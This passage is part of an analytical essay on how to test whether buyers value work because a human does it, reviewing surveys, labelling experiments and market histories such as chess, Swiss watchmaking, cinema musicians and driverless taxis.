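The most direct way to separate these reasons is the matched-performance test, which is to ask whether the buyer would still want a person if a machine were at least as good in every other respect and no more expensive. In *Performance or Principle*, a survey of Americans' attitudes to AI in 940 occupations, Friis and Riley (2025) similarly distinguish objections based on performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist however capable it becomes.

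The test correctly excludes most jobs that only seem to depend on a human doing them. If the machine is assumed to be as reliable as a person, customers don't need a human as a sign of quality, and if it also costs no more than a person, employers don't need a human to save computing power. To exclude jobs that need a human only for liability, the test must also assume that someone will pay if things go wrong.

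However, people find it hard to imagine the machine that the test requires. Someone who has used only irritating chatbots may agree to suppose that an artificial nurse is as kind as a human one, but still picture something like those chatbots and so judge present machines instead. We should therefore be cautious about surveys, since respondents can say they want a human on principle when they really doubt that the machine would be any good.

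It is also unclear whether "every other respect" includes qualities such as a therapist's sympathy. If it does, a machine that feels nothing hasn't matched the therapist, and the test can't be applied. If sympathy is instead treated as part of being human, a patient who wants it counts as wanting a human, even though she might accept a conscious machine. Whoever writes the question has to choose between these readings, and the choice can determine the answer.

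Some people will also refuse the machine because they object to AI in general. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents research in which most American opponents of AI said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. People's moral views about AI in art, legal tools, chatbots and romance also reflected a single general attitude. A person like this might turn down an AI plumber without placing any special value on having a human fix her sink, and she might be happy with a machine that had no AI in it. Asking about jobs where it clearly doesn't matter whether a human does the work would help to identify such people.

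The other test is whether a satisfied buyer would object if she found out that a machine had secretly done the work. This avoids the problem of imagining a perfect machine, because she has already had the result and liked it. The test works well for the parishioner whose confessor turns out to be a robot, and also for sport. Fans who discovered that their favourite sprinter was a robot would feel that the races hadn't counted, however exciting they had been.

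A customer who is angry to learn that a machine did the work may only be angry about being deceived. A diner might object to machine-made pasta sold as "hand-rolled" even if she would have ordered it from an honest menu. One remedy is to imagine that the seller never mentioned who did the work. Another is to reverse the substitution. A customer who pays for a machine-made suit and later learns that a tailor sewed it by hand has been misled in the same way. If she is pleased or doesn't care, then any anger she would feel at a machine-made suit sold as handmade probably has something to do with the missing human.

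Even an honest substitution can annoy people for other reasons. An art collector may worry about her picture's resale price, which depends on what other buyers want, and a patient may worry about whom to sue.

Both tests share a problem that Kysar identifies in labelling policy. What people want depends partly on what they are told, so a government can't first observe their preferences and then decide what to tell them. Manufacturers in the United States rarely have to disclose how they make things, so shoppers may buy machine-made goods for years without showing whether they mind. But a question that draws attention to the machine might create the objection it was supposed to detect. Neither test is conclusive, but if buyers want a human under both, and still want one when nobody has lied to them, that is good evidence that the job depends on a human doing it.

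### Four jobs, task by task

The tests give clearer answers about tasks than about whole jobs. Fans pay to see a footballer play, for example, and would object to a robot in his place. They wouldn't ask for their money back if software studied the opposing defence for him or wrote his sponsored posts, though some might be disappointed about the posts. He has to do his own fitness training, but only because nobody else can do it for him.

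Suits points out that established sports develop supporting roles, such as coaches, critics and record keepers. These roles differ in how much they depend on a human doing them. A machine could keep the statistics without upsetting anyone. Coaching is less clear, because some fans also see a match as a contest between two managers and might feel cheated if software picked the team.

Canon law already specifies who may perform many of a priest's tasks. Only a priest can consecrate the bread and wine, but deacons and lay people appointed by the Church may distribute communion. Somebody must also enter confirmations in a register, but probably no parishioner minds who types the names. Preaching is harder to classify. A congregation might accept a homily that the priest had drafted with AI, but it might object if he plainly didn't mean it. Sitting with the sick falls under empathy, and the visitor's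 ordination may matter less to the patient than his company.

Several parts of a nurse's work seem to be valued because a human does them, but are valued for other reasons. When she checks a dose before giving a drug, patients want it to be right, and the hospital wants a licensed person to be responsible. When she watches monitors overnight, they want her to notice if something goes wrong, which a reliable machine could do just as well. Comforting a frightened patient and telling a family about a death are the tasks most likely to pass both tests. For washing and other intimate care, the human premium may even be negative, since some patients would be less embarrassed by a machine.

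The bespoke tailor is the most difficult of the four, because a suit needn't show that a human made it. A scanner could take the measurements, and few customers would care who sent the invoice, though some would miss the conversation at fittings. A customer could be paying for the tailor's sewing because it gives a better fit, because the suit is rare, or because she likes knowing that a person sewed it. If a machine matched the fit and she still wanted the tailor, rarity might be the reason. We could then offer her a machine-made suit that the maker promised never to repeat. If she turned that down too, she would probably be paying to have a human do the sewing.

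### The doctor who delivers the diagnosis

Imas thinks performers are a misleading model for future human work, because most jobs mix tasks that need a person with tasks that don't. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives the example of a doctor, who fills in insurance documents and calls drug companies. Talking to patients is a smaller part of the job. Machines might take over everything except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients would pay more for a person to do those two tasks, Imas would count the job as part of his relational sector.

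That is a reasonable way to identify jobs that will survive, but a poor way to count work. Suppose the doctor spends one hour in ten with patients and machines can do the rest. All ten hours depend on a human if we count by occupation, but only one does if we count by task. This could make a large difference to a definition of AGI based on how much work machines can do.

The person who gives patients bad news might not need to be a doctor. Once a machine makes the diagnosis and plans the treatment, a nurse well trained in breaking bad news might do it as well as a physician, and for less money. There could then be far fewer doctors, even though people still did the task that patients want from a human. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School also focuses on tasks in its advice to companies, suggesting that they keep people involved in morally sensitive tasks and design the AI around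 them.

Imas proposes to measure these preferences by offering people different versions of a service and seeing how much they would pay for each. One version would be fully automated, and another would be the same except that a human did one task. The difference in what people would pay would be the human premium for that task. He told Patel that nobody has collected such data, so any list of relational jobs is still partly guesswork.

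Still, tasks aren't perfectly separable. A patient may want the person who tells her she has cancer to be the one who examined her, or at least to understand the scan well enough to answer questions. In that case, some of the conversation's value comes from work a machine could have done, and a price for the conversation alone would leave that value out.

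## Do people still want a human when the machine is better and cheaper?

For most occupations, Americans say they don't want a human when the machine is better and cheaper. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each read the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations, picked at random from 940, which gave 23,570 ratings. They first said whether AI should take over the job's core tasks, given what it can do now. They then answered again, imagining an AI that outperformed humans at those tasks for much less money. This second question comes close to the matched-performance test.

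*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that 30% of occupations had majority support for automation with today's AI, and 58% did with better and cheaper AI. Roughly 40% of the occupations that had lacked majority support therefore gained it, presumably because people had doubted the technology.

The same people gave both answers, one after the other, and being asked to imagine a much better AI could lead them to think their answers should change, which may have inflated the rise. But respondents who couldn't quite picture such an AI would have changed their answers too little, and it is hard to know which error was larger.

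Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) reports a percentage of occupations as a percentage of jobs, but the survey gives an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions. Each occupation also received only about 25 ratings, so 13 people could make a majority. The overall percentages are therefore much more reliable than the result for any single occupation.

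### The jobs that stayed off limits

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it works. Participants rated seven statements from 1 to 7, including that the job should stay off limits to machines no matter how advanced AI becomes, and that they would feel betrayed if they found out AI was doing it. Friis and Riley counted an occupation as morally repugnant to automate only if the 95% confidence interval for its average score was entirely above the midpoint of 4.

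About 12% of the occupations, or roughly 110, qualified. Clergy scored highest in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. Athletes scored 5.52, while file clerks were at the low end with 2.17.

Most of these are plausible examples of human-provenance work, but the scale measures what respondents think society should allow, whereas human-provenance work depends on what buyers want. Administrative law judges scored 5.62, although nobody buys their rulings. A respondent without children may think robot childcare is wrong even though she will never pay for childcare.

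The 12% is best read as the share of clear cases. Each occupation had only 25 ratings, which typically varied by about two points, so an occupation would need an average of nearly 4.8 to qualify. Some jobs that people mildly object to automating on principle would miss that cut-off only because the sample was small.

News coverage often mentions another figure, 42%, but describes it inconsistently. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by SUFE, a Shanghai university, says people were "ambivalent" about automating nearly 42% of professions. Allwork.Space says they resisted it. The difference is confusing because Friis and Riley also use "morally ambivalent" as a label for occupations whose confidence interval includes 4.

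The 42% is most likely the remainder after the 58%. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a set of seminar slides that discusses the survey, gives the figure as 58.3%, which leaves 41.7% of occupations without majority support for automation even if AI were better and cheaper. If 42% is the remainder, it includes the 12%, and in about 30% of occupations most people withheld their support without finding automation clearly repugnant.

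That middle group probably contains little work valued because a human performs it. SUFE's examples of jobs people were reluctant to automate include nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. Few households would pay extra for electricity from a reactor with human operators. Respondents may have doubted that the AI was safe, or wanted bakers to keep their jobs.

People were far more accepting of AI that helps a human worker. Support for that was about 94% with today's AI and 96% with the advanced version. A rule against automating an occupation could therefore still allow machines to do most of its tasks.

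Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which work they would give to generative AI, and why. The answers suggest that people decide task by task. One academic would let it find the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because that "wouldn't be my contribution". The interviewees were describing their own standards for their work, so the interviews don't show what the students would have minded.

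### The same work with a different label

People answering a survey have to imagine that the machine is as good as the human. In an experiment, researchers can keep the quality equal by showing everyone the same work and changing only the label for who made it.

In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they liked a series of pictures and how beautiful, profound and valuable they found each one. AI had generated all the pictures, as The Decoder notes in *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated*, but some were labeled as human-made. Participants gave higher ratings to the pictures with that label.

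In a second study, the researchers looked for the reasons. People were more likely to see a story behind a picture if they thought a human had made it, and seeing a story increased their enjoyment of how the picture looked. The effort they imagined behind the work mattered too. Participants with a favourable attitude to AI were less biased in judging profundity and worth.

This is evidence of a taste for human work, since the pictures were equally good. But the label changed how beautiful a picture seemed, so this isn't quite a case of people preferring the human picture while finding both equally beautiful. Someone who learned the truth might feel that she had misjudged the picture or that she had lost something she valued, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The participants also didn't have to pay for the pictures.

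Low ratings for AI art may also reflect a dislike of AI more than a preference for human work. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Horton, White and Iyengar report six experiments with 2,965 people. In one exercise, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less, according to Columbia Business School. But a "human-made" label added value only when people also saw art labelled as AI-made. The effects were weaker when people had no direct comparison.

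A study that shows buyers human and AI work side by side will tend to find a larger human premium than one in which each buyer sees a single item. A gallery that sells only human work might therefore gain little from saying so, unless its customers have been looking at AI art elsewhere. More and more of them will have been, so the side-by-side comparison isn't artificial.

Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes a similar reaction to writing. In 16 experiments, readers compared poems and stories and consistently gave lower ratings to those labelled as AI-generated. The commentary defends this preference for human creation as part of how people relate to art. That may be right, but the ratings don't show how much extra readers would pay for a human author.

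Research on handmade goods predates today's AI, so hostility to AI affects its results less. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade than to those described as machine-made. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, interpret the handmade label as a reminder of the human care in the object. Fuchs and colleagues write that buyers feel handmade products contain love, and they found the effect for gifts to loved ones but not for gifts to more distant acquaintances. This suggests that buyers value the human work itself, because a belief that handmade things are better made would apply to both kinds of gift.

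Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) compared human with robotic labour and found that people preferred human labour more strongly for symbolic goods, which they use to express something about themselves. They linked this to a desire for unique things. If so, a person may want a human-made ring but not care whether a person or a robot made her saucepan. Rarity may also account for some of the apparent premium on human work.

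### How much of the premium is exclusivity?

In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested the value of exclusivity with real money. In their first experiment, 118 people could buy a custom T-shirt. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had written a higher figure bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by giving a false figure. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude a few people from buying.

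The median amount people would pay was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people couldn't, which is the source of Imas's statement that exclusion roughly doubled willingness to pay. The average rose less, by nearly 50% according to the paper's introduction. In a later experiment with 100 people and an art print, the median was $4 without exclusion and $6 with it. That is a 50% increase, although Imas writes in his essay that the median "again nearly doubles".

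Another of their experiments helps to explain the effect. Its 446 main participants bid for the print while the number of other people who might miss out on it varied from one to three. When participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, they bid 68 cents more if three people might miss out than if only one might. The number made no significant difference when they knew that the others wanted it no more than they did. Participants seem to have enjoyed having something that other people wanted and couldn't get.

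None of these experiments compared a human-made product with a machine-made one, so they don't measure a human premium at all.

In *Art and the machine* (2026), Mandel and Imas had people bid for physical art prints after reading how far AI had been involved in making them. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. He gives a different account in Patel's *Economics of AGI* episode, where he says that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but that there was "no difference" for the AI-made print.

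The written figures are more precise and probably the better guide. He may have been simplifying in conversation, or the 21% may have been too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but those are guesses. By the written figures, making a print unique raises the ratio of the human price to the AI price by about 19% (1.44 / 1.21 = 1.19). If a human-made print with many copies sold for $12 and an AI-made one for $10, unique versions would sell for about $17.30 and $12.10.

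Exclusivity can enlarge the human premium, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Imas told Patel that buyers of a unique human-made print feel a connection with the artist, which they lose when there are hundreds of copies. A buyer who wanted only rarity should have valued a unique AI print as highly as a unique human-made one, but she might have doubted that the AI print would stay unique. Imas suggests that people assume AI work can always be reproduced, whatever the seller promises. That assumption would be a belief about the product rather than a taste for human work.

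McGurk and Khachaturov note that, in the same study, even a small amount of AI involvement lowered the value of a print by a surprisingly large amount, as if the AI had contaminated it. If that holds elsewhere, many buyers pay a premium for work that is entirely human, and an artist who uses even a little help from a machine loses much of that premium.

### When buyers put money on it

The labels experiments might exaggerate what people would pay, because participants can give a picture a low score without losing any money. *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025) describes how Abel and Johnson tested this at Bowdoin College. They gave participants a short story written by an AI, but told half of them that a human wrote it. After reading the first half of the story, participants could give up some of their payment for taking part in order to read the rest.

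Readers who knew that an AI had written the story judged it more harshly and found it less authentic and more predictable, but they gave up as much money to finish it as the other readers did. Almost 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for the story if an AI had written it. Abel and Johnson concluded that many consumers seem "unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

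In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a market to study the same question. Across three studies with 1,025 Americans, some people designed computer games and others paid to play them. Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, similar to Tetris or Pong, and had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. Other games came from an AI that wrote its own instructions in a single message and could not test the result.

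Buyers in the first study would pay an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. They rated games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, higher in quality than games by amateurs but lower than the AI's. They also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than the human-designed ones.

The experiment tested for a human premium by telling some buyers who had designed each game and leaving others to guess. If people valued human design in itself, the AI's lead should have been smaller among buyers who knew. It was 6.0 cents among them and 6.8 cents among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers who weren't told couldn't identify the human games. They put the chance of human design at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. Buyers who were told later remembered the designer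 correctly for 93% of games, so they had paid attention.

This is a better test than most. It compares the same difference in quality with and without the labels, so the human and AI games don't need to be equally good. Buyers spent their own bonuses, and some knew their money would go to the human designer, but knowing this made no detectable difference either.

The result is less precise than "no human premium" suggests, however. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the data are compatible with a human premium of almost 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the price of a human-designed game. Even that premium would only just have offset the AI's advantage in quality. The data do rule out anything like the 62% gap that Horton, White and Iyengar found in one exercise.

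The human designers had used AI to write all the code, so buyers were choosing between a person working with an AI and an AI on its own. If Mandel and Imas are right about contamination, neither product would have seemed properly human. That could reconcile the results for the games with those for the art prints. It wouldn't explain the result for the short story, because half of Abel and Johnson's readers thought a human had written it.

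Another explanation is that people want different things from a print and a game. A print hangs on a wall for years, and its owner can tell visitors about the artist. Buyers usually played these games for about a minute and had nothing to keep. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about star musicians and authors. They also think buyers might care more if they knew the producer. People who buy from a portrait painter or a village potter often do know the producer.

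Before seeing the AI's work, amateur designers expected its games to sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professional designers expected a gap of 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing the game. People can evidently overestimate how much better humans are at creative work, so some of the preference for humans in surveys probably comes from a mistaken belief about quality, even when the question tells respondents to assume that the machine is better.

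### Preachers and carers

Clergy and childcare workers had the highest repugnance scores in the survey, so experiments on games and stories don't test the jobs where resistance is strongest. In an unusually direct test for religion, *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson and colleagues, 2023) studied people who had heard a robot or a human preach at a Buddhist temple in Japan and a Taoist temple in Singapore. People found the robots less credible than the human preachers, and donated less after hearing them.

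The temple studies measured real donations, but they didn't hold the quality of the sermon equal, because a robot and a priest differ in voice, timing and much else. An online study of American Christians controlled for quality by giving everyone the same sermon and changing only its supposed author. Readers still found the AI less credible than a human, partly because they didn't believe it could think and feel.

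A preacher asks people to live by certain beliefs, and it is difficult to accept this from a machine that may not believe anything. People can have this objection without thinking that the sermon was badly written or that a preacher must be human, so a robot that they regarded as conscious might do better.

Evidence about care is weaker because it comes mainly from asking people what they approve of. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) gives average ratings for 100 uses of AI. Relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent, including companionship and personal hygiene, scored 2.82, below spiritual guidance from an AI (3.03) and a car with no human on board (3.43). Letting AI make hiring decisions without human review scored lower, at 2.73.

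People worry that a machine making hiring decisions will be unfair and that nobody will answer for it. They don't usually think that a hiring decision loses its value because no human made it. The care robot's similar score may reflect the same kind of worry, about a fall in the bathroom for example, especially as respondents didn't have to assume that the robot was good at its job. The description also combines company with washing, and a parent might want a human for one and a machine for the other.

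McGurk and Khachaturov cite some evidence in the other direction, from research on the emotional bonds that users have formed with chatbots such as Replika. They argue that such chatbots mostly fill a gap where no human was available, and that clients of a professional therapist pay for the attention of a person who has chosen to give it and is accountable for it. This distinction is sensible, but it explains why clients should value a human therapist, not how much they do. Measuring that would require an experiment offering equally effective human and machine therapists at realistic prices.

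### Do stated attitudes predict purchases?

The main objection to the survey evidence is that people say they want humans but then buy whatever is better or cheaper.

| Study | Was quality held equal? | Real money? | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friis and Riley | Respondents imagined a better AI | No | Mostly doubts about quality, with moral objections to automating about 12% of occupations |
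| Bellaiche and colleagues | Yes, only labels differed | No | A taste for human art, which also affects how good it looks |
| Horton, White and Iyengar | Yes, for the label comparisons | No | A penalty for AI, strongest in direct comparisons |
| Imas and Madarász | Yes, identical goods | Yes | A taste for exclusivity, with no machine-made version |
| Mandel and Imas | Descriptions of AI involvement varied | Yes | A taste for human art, partly tied to exclusivity |
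| Abel and Johnson | Yes, the same story | Yes | Lower ratings for AI but no human premium |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No, but some buyers chose blind | Yes | No detectable human premium |
| Jackson and colleagues | Only in the online study | Donations at the temples | Doubts about whether a machine can be a credible preacher |

The objection is strong for creative work. SUFE's article lists artists among the occupations that Friis and Riley's respondents found it repugnant to automate, so we can compare what people say with what they pay. Readers and players paid as much for work they knew an AI had produced. Abel and Johnson's study gives especially strong reason to doubt the surveys, because the same readers who criticised the AI's story paid to finish it. But buyers of art prints paid more for a human's work, so the preference doesn't always disappear when money is involved.

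A person can also consistently object to something as a citizen and buy it as a customer. Someone might vote to keep human illustrators in work and still choose the cheaper picture book, because her one purchase won't save anybody's job. Friis and Riley asked what AI should be used for, which is closer to asking what people want as citizens. Their 12% may therefore be a better guide to which jobs people would want laws to protect than to what they would pay for.

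We can learn much less about care, ministry and sport from the purchases in these experiments. Losing 40 cents on a dull game matters little, and parents choosing a nursery may think quite differently. We also don't know how large a discount it would take for people to stop insisting on a human. A family that rejects robot childcare at a 10% discount might accept it at 90%.

The 58% is hypothetical too. Riley warns in SUFE's article that people may be less comfortable with automation once it "actually starts happening". They might then miss a human in jobs where they hadn't expected to, or they might get used to the machine. More experiments with payments are planned. *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich, 2026) registered auctions of artworks and of mugs with poems on them, in which only some bidders learn whether the work is by a human or an AI. The mugs should help show whether a human premium extends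 beyond art to everyday objects.

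## What happened in markets where machines caught up with people?

Most of those experiments took less than an hour, but in some real markets buyers have been able to choose a better or cheaper machine for decades. What happened in these markets depends on whether we count an activity's survival, its revenue, or the number of people who make a living from it. An activity survives if some people still get paid for it, whether its revenue shrinks or grows. In some of these markets, sales boomed while most of the jobs disappeared.

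### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov later wrote that he had wondered whether tournaments and sponsors would survive if people thought the best player was a machine. He put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. These teams were supposed to beat a computer playing alone. Computers have since improved so much that a human partner may add nothing, but ordinary chess between two people has grown enormously.

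Chess.com, a website where people play each other, had one million members in 2010 and 100 million in 2022, according to its *Chess Stats* page. It passed 250 million in early 2026. Membership overstates use because it includes people who opened an account and stopped using it, but 9.7 million people used the site on an average day in the first quarter of 2026, almost 18% more than a year earlier. Most of them presumably came to play, so they are customers, like the amateur runners in London. People evidently didn't lose interest in chess when machines became better at it, but these figures don't show that anyone earns a living from it.

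Prize money has improved for the best chess players. The Bridge, an Indian sports site, counted 17 people who won more than $100,000 in 2024. Firstpost counted 26 in 2025, when Magnus Carlsen led with about $1.46 million. New events helped, including the chess tournament at the 2025 Esports World Cup in Riyadh, which had a prize pool of $1.5 million, a record for fast chess, according to The Bridge's *How much prize money did Arjun Erigaisi win* (2025). According to ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026), most of today's top players are millionaires, while professionals once barely earned enough to live on.

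The current world championship match began in Geneva on 24 November 2026. The players share $2.5 million under the match regulations of FIDE (2026), the international chess federation. Each normally gets $200,000 for every game he wins, and they split the rest equally. Salesforce, a software company, is paying $9 million in cash as part of a three-year sponsorship, according to an interview published by ChessBase India. Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) presents the match as a contest between two of the world's youngest grandmasters, Gukesh of India and Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Two chess programs would play better, but coverage of them could not draw on the players' ages or nationalities.

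The prize fund looks less impressive next to an earlier one. In 1990, seven years before Deep Blue's victory, Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million, or more than $7 million in today's money. The recent boom also had causes that have little to do with computers' strength, such as the pandemic, live streaming and the popular 2020 television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. Chess therefore shows that a market for human play can survive superhuman machines, but not that the machines help it.

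Chess also shows how few jobs a thriving activity can support. Only 26 people won $100,000 in prizes at a game with hundreds of millions of registered players. Prize money leaves out income from coaching, sponsorship and streaming, but a few stars dominate streaming too. Sherwood News reports that one of them, Levy Rozman, had five million YouTube subscribers. Chess.com has 668 staff, about 25 times the number of players who won $100,000. ChessBase sells its program Fritz as a personal chess coach, so human coaches may be losing work to machines even though people don't want machines in tournaments.

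### Runners and watchmakers

Machines caught up with runners only recently. When humanoid robots first ran a half-marathon in Beijing, in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes and most of the others didn't finish. A year later the winning robot was faster than any human. The London Marathon had a record field a week later, but those runners had signed up months earlier, so their number reflects demand for running before robots were any good at it. Entries, television contracts and prize money over the next few years will be better evidence of whether robots affect that demand.

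Quartz watches, which keep time with a battery and a vibrating crystal, went on sale in 1969 and soon became cheaper and far more accurate than mechanical ones. According to the Swiss watch industry's trade federation, the industry employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s.

Expensive mechanical watches then came back into fashion. According to the federation's figures, Switzerland exported 29.8 million watches in 2011, and its watch exports that year were worth 19.3 billion francs. In 2024 it exported only 15.3 million, about half as many, but its exports were worth about 26 billion francs, roughly a third more. Roughly 65,000 people worked in the industry by then, so it had regained a little over half of the jobs it had lost. Neither the value of exports nor the number of watches is enough on its own to judge how far the industry had recovered.

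The revival of mechanical watches is weaker evidence than it first appears that people value work because a human did it. Quartz replaced a mechanism rather than a person, and Swiss factories make most parts of a mechanical watch with machines. Some buyers care about the hand-finishing, but others want a status symbol, an heirloom or a clever piece of engineering. Mechanical watches also don't account for all the jobs that came back, since the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, did much to rescue the industry. The revival most clearly shows that people will pay more for a product that does its main job worse.

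### Cinema musicians and handloom weavers

Large American cinemas had orchestras to accompany silent films, and small ones had a pianist or an organist. *The Jazz Singer*, the first full-length film with synchronised singing and speech, opened in October 1927. Musicians lost 22,000 theatre jobs within three years and gained only a few hundred jobs recording soundtracks, according to their union, the American Federation of Musicians.

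The union tried to save the jobs by appealing to the public's preference for real musicians. It spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements, many of which showed a robot playing "canned" music to an unhappy audience. Too few filmgoers stayed away for the campaign to work. The Depression began during this period and probably cost some musicians their jobs, but cinemas didn't rehire them when it ended.

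Film soundtracks were recordings of human orchestras, so their success doesn't show that audiences were indifferent to whether a human made the music. One orchestra could now serve thousands of cinemas that had no musicians in the building. A preference for human work protects many jobs only if each customer needs a separate performance, or at least a person in the room. Nurses and priests meet this condition much better than singers do.

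Live performance also survived alongside film but lost market share. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell notes that people spend much more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket is often more expensive. Someone who looked only at theatre ticket prices would therefore overestimate how much work there is for actors.

Artisans fared even worse. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers around 1820 and about 43,000 by 1850, and their pay had collapsed well before most of them left the trade. Meanwhile, the country was producing far more cloth than ever. Hand weaving survived the loss of nearly all its jobs, and a few people still make a living from it.

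Factory competition lowered hand workers' earnings instead of turning their work into a luxury. McGurk and Khachaturov concede that this is the most relevant precedent for their forecast of a growing premium on human work, and that it counts against them. They argue that AI is different because it also floods the market for things people value for their meaning and authorship, such as pictures and stories, which makes human authorship scarce in that market. That is possible, but a shirt's maker had also become harder to find by 1850, and scarcity raises a price only if people want the scarce thing.

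Imas, however, argues that most nineteenth-century households bought cheap machine-made shirts because they were poor and needed shirts. He thinks people will spend more on human work once machine-made goods are cheap enough and incomes are high enough. If he is right, the decline of artisans was one stage in a longer process.

Imas is probably right about why the weavers lost. But his explanation fits both a decline and a later revival, so the history is hard to use as a test. Clothes have been cheap in rich countries for decades, and weavers and tailors haven't returned in large numbers. Imas could reply that the money went to restaurants, teachers and nurses. If so, the preference for human work may be strong across the economy without being enough to bring back any particular trade.

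### Driverless taxis and artificial companions

In some markets, many buyers seem to prefer the machine. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that similar journeys in San Francisco cost an average of $20.43 with Waymo, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Waymo still gave more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as the year before.

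For these passengers the human premium looks negative. They paid about a third more than Uber's price to travel without a driver, perhaps because they wanted privacy, trusted the car's driving or didn't want to make conversation. The true gap is smaller than the difference in fares because nobody tips a Waymo, and some passengers were tourists who wanted to try it once. Waymo also had so few cars that it could charge a high price and serve only the keenest customers. The fares therefore show only that a substantial minority preferred the machine.

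Trammell expects nearly everyone to prefer driverless taxis eventually, especially once they come with a robot that carries the bags. He offers no figures, but his reasoning is good. A passenger's time is limited, and a ride with a human driver takes time she could spend in a better car. If she disliked the ride enough, she would turn down an Uber even if it were free. But by the end of 2025, driverless taxis had barely affected drivers' jobs. Uber was handling more than 30 million trips and deliveries worldwide every day, over twice as many as Waymo completed in a year.

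Taxi passengers mostly want to get somewhere, so it isn't surprising that they will give up the driver. Many teenagers also use machines for companionship, where a human might be expected to matter more. When Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed teenagers in 2025, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Around a third said these conversations were at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Most still spent more time with their friends. Chatbots are free and available at any hour, so many of the teenagers may have used them when they had nobody else to talk to.

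McGurk and Khachaturov think professional therapists are safer from this kind of competition. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, gives some reason to doubt this. In results published in 2025, users with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, and they rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

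The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not a therapist, so no participant chose the chatbot over a human. The people who most object to therapy chatbots are also unlikely to volunteer to test one. But the trial undermines the idea that patients can't form a bond with software. If a human therapist's only advantage is having real feelings, some patients may not pay much for it, particularly when a human costs $150 an hour.

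### Why did Starbucks hire more baristas?

Imas's example of Starbucks points the other way. The company went back to hiring baristas after years of automation. Imas quotes its chief executive, Brian Niccol, who said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats" had persuaded customers to stay longer. Imas takes this as an early sign that customers will pay for human involvement even when the product is very standardised.

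Only the handwritten notes on that list clearly depend on a human. A robot can fill a ceramic cup, and a chair is just as comfortable when a machine makes the coffee, so customers may just have wanted a nicer café.

Extra baristas also shorten the queue. Niccol said in 2025 that Starbucks had removed staff in the hope that equipment would make up for them, and that this hadn't worked. It sounds as if the equipment wasn't good enough, in which case Starbucks could reverse its decision to add baristas once the equipment improved. The company was also introducing software to set the order in which baristas made drinks, so it hadn't given up on automation. It changed its menu, service and cafés at around the same time, which makes it very hard to say what the baristas' friendliness contributed.

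Luckin Coffee overtook Starbucks in China by sales in 2023, largely with small shops where customers order on an app and collect their drinks. Luckin was also much cheaper, so its success shows that many coffee drinkers will accept less human contact for a lower price, but not that they dislike baristas. Starbucks illustrates Imas's theory but is rather poor evidence for it until someone runs a test that keeps the chairs, prices and waiting times the same and varies only whether a person or a machine hands over the cup.

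### Songs that nobody can tell apart

In all of these markets, customers knew whether they were dealing with a person, but people streaming music may not. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, roughly a third of all uploads. These songs accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, with bots playing the songs to generate royalties.

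AI songs' low share of listening may not reflect a preference for human musicians, because most songs by unknown humans also attract almost no listeners. Deezer also removed AI songs from its recommendations, so its customers were less likely to come across them. Listeners who do hear AI music often don't notice. In a survey Deezer commissioned of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed to distinguish AI songs from human ones. The Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before its creators admitted to using AI.

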